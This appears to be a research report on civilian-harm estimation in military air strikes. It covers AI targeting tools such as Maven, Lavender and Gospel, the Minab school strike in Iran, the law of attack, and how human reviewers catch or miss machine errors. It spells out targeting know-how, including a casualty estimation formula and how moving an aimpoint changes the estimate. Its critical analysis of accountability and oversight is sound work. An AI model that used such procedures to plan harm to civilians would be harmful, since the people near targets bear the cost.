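- The aircraft can attack from a direction that keeps civilian buildings out of the way, since most fragments fly forwards.
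- The analyst can take account of walls, trees or other buildings that shield civilians.
- Planners can move the aimpoint, for example to the far corner of the target.

These measures have drawbacks. A buried warhead may do too little damage, and a fixed direction of attack may take the crew over an anti-aircraft gun.

If the danger remains, the analyst estimates casualties for each affected building at level 5:

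casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose an enemy headquarters stands near a block of flats with 15,000 square feet of floor space, 40% of it inside the circle, so the affected area is 6,000 square feet. The population table gives two people per 1,000 square feet by day and six at night. The building reaches only the outer half of the circle, so the casualty factor is 0.25 and the estimate is three casualties by day and nine at night. If the limit is five, the analyst would write "day attack only".

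If any part of the building reaches the inner half, the casualty factor is 1 and the estimate would be 12 by day and 36 at night. Moving the aimpoint by two metres can therefore quadruple the estimate, although the real danger hardly changes. The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count.

In 2018, according to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, the US military dropped its standard term for the casualty limit, "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", from its doctrine. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued in the newspaper that such a limit forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council still authorises a level of collateral damage.

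### People and buildings the estimate misses

The method leaves out people whose presence analysts cannot predict, such as pedestrians and drivers. Analysts should include a football crowd or rush-hour traffic if they have information about it, but the estimate would not include a school bus that happens to stop at a farm. The method also assumes that weapons work as designed. It excludes secondary explosions because analysts cannot predict them consistently, although exploding shells may be the main danger to a nearby village when aircraft bomb an ammunition depot.

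Outdated information about buildings can cause larger errors. The images behind an estimate should be less than 90 days old, or 180 if intelligence gives no indication of change. But a family can move into an empty house in a day, and there may be no indication of change only because nobody has looked. If the records list the block of flats as a warehouse with 0.2 people per 1,000 square feet, the night-time estimate falls from nine casualties to one. If they list it as part of the headquarters, the analyst may count no civilians there. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) attributes the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated target data of this kind.

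An estimate of civilian harm cannot help if the staff have chosen the wrong target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. In Belgrade, even a perfect estimate of the harm around the supposed headquarters would have counted the people in the embassy as headquarters staff.

Urgent targets often get a cruder estimate, which a controller on the ground or the aircrew may give verbally. The Joint Chiefs call this practice "degraded", and it normally excludes level 4. The method requires no estimate for aircraft guns of up to 105 millimetres, such as those on gunships, because the main risk is where the shells land rather than how large the explosions are.

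### Assessing damage with AI

Software that marks the differences between pictures taken before and after a strike saves the most time when hundreds of targets need checking. It works less well on strikes that use some of the methods for protecting civilians. For example, a bomb with a delayed fuse may leave a small hole in the roof and wreck the rooms below, so the building may look almost intact in a satellite picture.

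Suppose aircraft attack 100 targets and destroy 84, and the software correctly classifies 90% of the destroyed targets and 90% of the surviving ones. It will mark about 14 of the 16 surviving targets for a second strike, and about eight that were already destroyed. More than a third of the second strikes would be unnecessary, and some might hit people who had come to rescue the wounded. An analyst should check for other evidence, such as radio traffic or vehicles still using the site, before recommending another attack.

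Civilian deaths are even harder to count from the air. An aerial image may show that a block of flats has collapsed, but not how many people were inside. Software can search local news, social media and hospital reports for names and places, and a language model can translate them and group the reports that seem to describe the same strike. This search will miss people in areas without internet access, and may count one person twice if their name is spelled two ways. The results would still be valuable if staff compared them with the estimates made before the strikes. An assessment based only on aerial images would tend to confirm low estimates, because it misses many of the dead.

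### What the law requires

Much of the law on attacks is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It binds 30 of NATO's 32 members, all except the United States, which signed but never ratified it, and Türkiye. American and Turkish forces must still obey customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them binding. Just Security notes that lawyers widely regard the definition of a military objective in article 52 and the precautions in article 57 as part of customary law.

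Under the principle of distinction in articles 51 and 52, forces may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The depot qualifies while it supplies shells to the front, but a long-abandoned one might not. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Article 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as shelling a whole town because it contains several separate military targets.

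The proportionality rule in articles 51 and 57 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test applies to what the attackers could expect beforehand, so a reckless strike may be unlawful even if it kills nobody, and a strike may be lawful even if an unforeseeable malfunction causes it to kill many people.

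Under article 57, attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If circumstances permit, they must warn civilians whom the attack may affect. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least.

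Which precautions are feasible depends partly on the available tools. When checking every building near a target against recent satellite images took a day, a commander with an hour to decide had a good reason not to do it. If software can do the check in a minute, that reason is much weaker. AI may therefore raise the standard of care the law demands as well as the number of strikes a force can carry out.

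### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own regulations. The Protocol does not oblige states to publish their reviews or share them with allies, so Germany may have to examine a missile that France has already reviewed.

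Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to know how often its software mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in which conditions. A software update can change how the weapon behaves, so a review of the original version may no longer be enough.

It is less clear whether article 36 covers decision-support software. A program that stores target folders is hardly a weapon, but one that ranks people for attack could count as part of a method of warfare even though a person makes the decision. NATO cannot join the Protocol, which is open only to states, so buying a program through the alliance does not settle whether each member has to review it. A sensible government would review any software that substantially affects the choice of targets, however it classifies the software.

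### American reservations about the law

The Protocol also contains the presumption that normally civilian objects are protected in cases of doubt. The United States rejected that presumption in its reservation to NATO's 2021 manual. But in July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its own manual on the law of war to recognise a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected, unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The reservation is therefore a poor guide to the American position since then.

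The old American objection was partly the practical concern that a presumption could encourage fighters to hide among civilians, as quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. In a separate article for the institute, a lawyer who used to advise American commanders argues that some doubt almost always remains and that the new text does not specify how much certainty an attacker needs. Abandoning the presumption would not solve this problem, because a commander would still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

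Another reservation concerns dual-use objects, which serve both military and civilian purposes. NATO's manual gives the example of a hospital that also houses an enemy command post. NATO considers that the hospital keeps its protected status as long as it still treats patients. The United States replies that an object is either a military objective or not, and that military use removes the protection. Otherwise, it argues, an enemy could make a command post immune by putting it in a working hospital. Germany likewise holds that a dual-use object is by definition a military objective.

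The proportionality rule makes this disagreement matter less in practice. Even under the American view, the patients remain civilians, and an attack that would harm an excessive number of them is unlawful. Hospitals also have special protection under the Geneva Conventions, which normally require a warning and time to comply before an attack. The American estimation method assigns every dual-use target to level 5 and normally counts everyone inside as a civilian.

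Civilian harm is harder to estimate when the target is a power station that serves both an army base and a city. The formula counts the workers inside but not the patients who may die when the city's hospitals lose electricity. An analyst could report three expected casualties for an attack that eventually kills hundreds. Lawyers disagree about how far such indirect harm counts towards proportionality, but a commander should at least know that the estimate excludes it.

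### How much of this work can software do?

Checking records is the best candidate for automation. At Kunduz in 2015, the headquarters had the no-strike list and the hospital's coordinates, but nobody matched them in time. A program can compare every new aimpoint with the list in less than a second and block the order until somebody responds. It can also warn that an image is 91 days old or that two databases classify a building differently. It cannot find a clinic missing from all the records, although image recognition might detect an ambulance outside.

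The estimation method also suits software because its steps are fixed and repeatable. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), authorised two automated tools. Modern software could recalculate the estimate for every available weapon whenever the aimpoint or the time of attack changed. It might also give a controller near a moving target a full estimate instead of a verbal guess. The results would still depend on accurate maps and population data.

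Judging whether civilian harm is excessive is different from estimating it, because the commander has to weigh the harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Three expected civilian casualties may be acceptable to stop a launcher that is firing at a city, but not to destroy a nearly empty depot. Software could rank the two attacks if somebody told it how to compare them, for example by setting the number of civilian casualties that destroying a launcher would justify. But that person would have made the hardest part of the decision in advance, without knowing what the particular launcher was doing or who lived beside it.

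Supporters of automation can reply that human estimates are also poor. The American course that qualifies analysts lasts five days, with 12 hours of practical exercises, though they need further certification before they start work. Defense Daily reports an argument that the existing model may systematically overestimate casualties in some cases and underestimate them in others. The Pentagon says its process is rigorous and that it regularly updates the method with data from strikes. Commanders may also judge identical cases differently, especially when they are tired or have just lost soldiers, whereas a program can apply the same rule every time.

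This reply is convincing for casualty estimates. Software does not have to be perfect to improve on an analyst with a population table, and a force can test it by comparing its predictions with what investigators later find on the ground. The reply is much weaker for the judgment of what is excessive, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to test against. A program trained on past approvals would learn what commanders had accepted, including their mistakes, and could repeat those mistakes in hundreds of strikes. Staff would do better to spend the time that software saves on arithmetic checking that the target is what they think it is, since misidentification causes most of the harm that the estimates fail to predict.

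## Combat use and the Minab school strike

Most of the public evidence on AI in real strikes comes from national operations, mainly American ones. There is no public record of NATO staff directing a strike with MSS NATO. The evidence therefore concerns another version of the software, used by American staff under American rules. It still matters to the other allies because they bought the same product and because NATO's target database comes mainly from an American one.

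### Early use in Syria and Iraq

The US military deployed Maven's image recognition to Iraq, Syria and Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, takes this date from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The first models' detection accuracy fell below 30% in new terrain, and at times below 10%, according to *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a version of Shabibi's article published in *The Intercept*. "Accuracy" could refer here to missed objects, false alarms or both.

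Shabibi also gives new details of the 2019 strike on a farm worker's vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha, which followed a detection by Maven's software. Most American surveillance covered the Islamic State leader's compound, 300 metres away, and human observers had missed the vehicle, so probably nobody had seen where its occupants came from or what they were doing. The detection was a good reason to point a camera at the vehicle, but it gave the commander very little information for deciding whether to attack.

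American officials first publicly linked AI to specific strikes in February 2024, after the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that computer vision had helped to find the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed a civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car when the strike hit it.

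A Centcom spokesperson first told Airwars that there was no indication that AI had picked out the car, and then that Centcom had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer is more worrying, because nobody can compare the results of strikes with and without AI if the files do not record which is which. Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they do not examine the technology behind the choice of target. This would be easy to fix. NGA, the agency that runs Maven's image recognition, already attaches a standard notice to AI-generated intelligence, and staff could copy that notice into the target file.

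### What the Somalia study counted

Without such records, Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after it in Somalia. Airwars lists alleged American strikes there since 2007 and the civilians whom local sources report killed or injured. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
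|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths, about 35 of the 54, comes from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The remaining 19 or so deaths come from the higher average toll per strike.

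The higher toll per strike may be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk to civilians in each strike had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still occur roughly one time in four.

The number of strikes rose, but the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", after which reported air strikes increased dramatically, according to Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia*. Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes about 15 months under strict rules and nine under looser ones. The "after" period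 falls entirely under the looser rules. Comparing it with only the nine months under looser rules would be fairer, although it would leave fewer strikes to count.

Adjusting for the number of strikes would not solve the problem either. The Pentagon wanted Maven to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. If it did, AI caused some of the additional strikes, and adjusting for them would remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Bot Mutiny quotes *The Intercept*'s own judgment that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

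The last year of the comparison may also reflect another team's counting methods, because the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. Airwars estimates on the same page that declared or likely American actions killed 91 to 167 civilians in almost 19 years. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, which suggests that the study includes strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* criticises Airwars' 2023 figures for attributing strikes to the United States when the sources do not directly implicate it. The same criticism applies to any count that includes alleged strikes.

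American casualty figures are no more reliable as a baseline. In early 2020, US Africa Command still maintained that hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child. Yet its internal documents, which The Intercept (2020) obtained, listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone.

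The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused additional deaths, and does not claim to. It gives somewhat more reason to doubt that AI makes strikes safer. If image recognition had greatly reduced mistakes, the share of strikes that harmed civilians should have fallen, unless the looser rules pushed it up by more.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Airwars found that the first days of bombing struck far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign.

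A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff chose the targets over a longer period. Most were presumably deliberate targets, some of which had been in American databases for years. Shortly before the war, after diplomatic talks collapsed, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg.

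Maven seems to have contributed mainly by preparing lists of proposed targets. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's investigation, describes how the software combined more than 150 sources of data. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing such lists and assessing how well each target fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. It sped up sorting and matching, but the lists were still no more accurate than the records they drew on.

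Accounts of how much Maven decided differ in their wording. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritising targets, according to The New Indian Express. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Both descriptions can be true if "generating" a target means retrieving a record from a database and moving it up a list for a person to approve.

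Less is known about what Anthropic's language model Claude did. Airwars reported in March that the military was using it in the bombing of Iran. By then Anthropic was openly in dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic's two restrictions would not obviously prevent planners from using Claude to summarise target files, since a person still approves each strike. But reports that the military used Claude do not establish what it contributed to any particular strike, including the one on Minab.

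The schedule made careful checking harder but not impossible. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 333 working hours, which 14 people could manage in three eight-hour days. Planners wanted to hit many targets at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that haste over planned targets is different from haste in combat, especially when the attacker chooses when to start. Because buildings can be struck later, Centcom could have left out every target without a recent photograph and accepted a somewhat smaller first wave.

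### The school in Minab

The first day's targets included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Most of what is known about the American side comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

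The change of use was easy to see. Commercial satellite images analysed for the Los Angeles Times account show walls and entrances separating the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, according to the Slovenian news site 24ur's article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May 2026 that the school was on an active cruise missile base. Even if the neighbouring compound was an active base, that would not make the walled-off school part of it.

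The main American intelligence database for targeting still listed the site as a Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to that database, so for about seven years the warning did not reach the record that planners used. By March 2026 a preliminary inquiry had found that Centcom derived the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*.

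NDTV cites a June report in *The New York Times* that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. Images of that age would date from about 2019, when the walls, the pitch and the playground had already been visible for at least a year. Either the images were older than reported, they were too coarse or too tightly cropped to show the school, or they did show it and nobody recognised it. A rule on the age of images would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the others.

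Staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, along with many other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then gave it the usual review. Confidence that it was a military site stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express.

On 28 February, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds. A Tomahawk flies to its coordinates from far away, so the launch crew could not see a playground as a pilot might have. Common Dreams reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact".

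Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Common Dreams, summarising an investigation by Drop Site News, gives 120 children and dozens of others. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, gives 168 civilians. ARY News reports 168 students and 14 teachers, 182 in all, but it may have mistaken the total for the number of students, since Press TV's total is also 168. The plausible range is therefore roughly 150 to 182, and in every version most of the dead were children.

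### Which checks failed

The officials described an accumulation of smaller errors. Each involved either a check already in American or NATO procedures or the training that any new software requires.

| Reported failure | What should have caught it | Reported reason that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The database still listed a Guard facility | Routine updating of target files | Nobody changed the entry after the walls went up |
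| The analyst's note did not reach the planners | Quality control of the intelligence | The note was in an unconnected system |
| The images were years old | The American limit of 90 or 180 days for images behind a harm estimate | Not explained |
| Reviewers accepted the old classification | Target validation and positive identification | Confidence in the entry stayed high |
| No specialist examined the risk to civilians | Review by a civilian-harm team | Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one and had no part in the planning |
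| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Training in what the software checks | The origin of the expectation is unclear |

Adding reviewers would not necessarily have helped. If five people each catch half of such errors and examine the site independently, only about 3% of errors get past all five. But if all five rely on the same database entry, they can all miss the same error. Positive identification depends on an *observed* function, and a classification from before 2017 is not an observation of how the building was used in 2026.

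The no-strike list may have been another missed chance to catch the error. If the school was on the list, somebody should have noticed that it matched the target. If it was not, checking the list could not have helped, just as checking the databases could not in Belgrade in 1999. In either case, comparing the target with an ordinary online map would probably have caught the error. This check would also flag many real military sites near a school or clinic, but an analyst could review those.

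The Pentagon had built up its civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut several of them by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. Their reviews were never mandatory, but they had become routine. Current and former officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole but less certain for Minab, where Bloomberg's account leaves open whether a review would have raised questions. A specialist who used the same database to map nearby civilians might have accepted the site's classification, but one who looked at a new satellite image would have had a good chance of noticing the football pitch.

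### Old data and over-reliance on Maven

The incorrect database entry was already years old when Centcom began to depend on Maven. A planner working from a printed list would have found the same classification and might well have chosen the same building. This is the best argument against calling the Minab strike an AI error, and the published evidence supports it. No published account describes image recognition mistaking a school for a barracks, or a program overruling an analyst who had doubts.

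Over-reliance on Maven is a separate finding. The officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies. People who expect this have less reason to check the age of a record themselves. But the officials did not say how many people expected it, or whether any of them handled the Minab file. So over-reliance is only a plausible contributing cause, and it is uncertain whether anyone would otherwise have ordered a new photograph.

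Maven may also have contributed by making the schedule possible. If the target lists had taken much longer to prepare, Centcom might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and left the school for later, when someone could have looked at it again. It might equally have rushed through the same list by hand. The administration ordered an overwhelming attack and could have allowed more time, whatever software its staff used.

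Palantir said it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and told Bloomberg there was no evidence that its software had caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract does not promise. A contract can settle who is liable, but it does not prevent users from misunderstanding what they see on a screen. Maven's design was seriously flawed if it displayed the Minab site without the date of its latest image. If it did show the date, the reviewers overlooked that warning.

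Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Centcom also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many errors they miss.

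The changes also leave the source of the error in place, because Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If Maven flags an outdated entry and nobody updates the database, the next program that reads the entry will repeat the mistake. That program could be a NATO system, given where NATO gets its data. Staff now have more reason to expect Maven to catch old data, so they may be even less likely to notice when it does not.

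### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon's full investigation began in March 2026. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said it was still under way.

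In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By late November, the Pentagon had still not published it. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. That deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon could keep describing the investigation as unfinished, and the committee could receive the report without the public seeing it.

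The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role Maven and other AI had played in identifying the school as a target. According to NDTV, the Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the investigation.

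The UN mission went further than the leaked American findings. It concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that both the strike and an attack that killed 22 people in Lamerd the same day were war crimes. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In November, lawyers such as Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still working from the available evidence.

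The public account of Minab therefore depends heavily on anonymous officials and on a company with an interest in defending its product. The officials' version fits the satellite images well and is probably right about the database. Their account of over-reliance is much harder to check, because that would require knowing what Maven displayed about the school and what each reviewer did with that information.

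### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Lavender raises a different concern because it reportedly classified people as fighters itself, whereas the software at Minab passed on an old human classification. According to Airwars, Lavender at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding only "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Israeli officers have compared Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites as targets, to a "mass assassination factory". The Israeli army disputes this picture and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers in a hurry can treat a database as a list of approved targets whatever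 its official purpose. The critical account comes mostly from anonymous insiders, and 20 seconds per target may not be typical.

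## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

A person approves almost every strike described so far, but this protects civilians from software errors only if the person notices them. Two opposite habits interfere with this review. Automation bias is trusting a machine too much, and algorithm aversion is rejecting its advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment?* that automation bias can make people act wrongly or fail to act. An analyst may accept the label "launcher" for a lorry although the drone's video shows it carrying timber, or may never look at the frames that the software left unmarked. Someone with algorithm aversion might ignore a correct warning that a supposed barracks has become a school.

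### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The two aircraft made up 18% of the 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged in the campaign, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory.

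The Patriot crews had some reason to trust the system. Their batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. But the coalition also flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even if the software misclassified an aircraft as a missile only once in a million observations, it would have done so several times during the war.

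The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army had taught its crews, mostly through fixed drills, to react quickly and trust the system without question. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but mainly blames the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures and trained its operators.

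The crews also had little to check the software against. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly. Batteries had few links to other radars, and some had only a weak link to their own battalion headquarters. Telling such a crew to be more sceptical would not have given them more information about the Tornado.

### The *Vincennes* and the climbing airliner

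On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but the ship's combat system, Aegis, had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

The crew's first mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. Just after it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic, an operator picked up a military transponder signal and reported that the aircraft was an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield, according to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

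A petty officer then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure an attack is under way misreads information that does not fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking the console in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

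*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history command, gives another reason for the confusion. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, to match the number another ship was using. It then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Both explanations may be partly right. If Cox is right about the track numbers, the system's data was accurate but its design helped to mislead the crew.

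Aegis displayed clues to the aircraft's identity, such as its climb and a transponder signal that civilian aircraft use, and left the conclusion to the crew. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, but they overstate what Aegis did when they write that it correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The crew acted against correct data, but mostly because they did not notice it.

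The commander of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, which did not have Aegis, also trusted the system too much that day. He saw that the aircraft was climbing and concluded that it was an airliner, but he did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that its better radar gave its crew a better picture.

The captain of the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats and had less than a minute for the final decision. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. The head of US Central Command thought the last report may have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter. Reading a console takes only a few seconds, but the captain had moved his best air defence officer to another post, and the inexperienced replacement did not provide the double check the ship needed.

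### An experiment with West Point cadets

Neither case shows how often people accept bad advice, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew corrects a machine in time. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure this rate in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The team selected these 702 from about 9,000 people because they were 25 or younger and had attended university.

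Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. A careful participant could work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but the picture completely hid one of the three features in the five harder ones.

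After giving a first answer, the participant usually received advice from what the survey described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. This adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. In control rounds, the participant received no advice and could not change the answer.

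| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer, in the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer, in the comparison of kinds of advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of easier rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
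| Kept their answer after right AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two sets of switching rates do not match, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. The summary tables leave out the control rounds, in which nobody could switch. Counting those as rounds without a switch would lower the rates only to about 20% and 12%, which does not fully explain the difference. The lower rates are roughly half the higher ones, possibly because the comparison counted only switches towards wrong advice. In both sets, cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public.

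The two sets of rates for following wrong advice are easier to reconcile because they cover different rounds. The 9.0% and 3.9% include rounds in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets cover only rounds with wrong AI advice, and they adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Neither the public nor the cadets treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. The public switched in 12.1% of rounds after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice, and the cadets in 6.5% and 6.1%. Testing mattered more to the cadets, who switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was fully tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response to testing was reasonable, although in this experiment both kinds of adviser were right only half the time.

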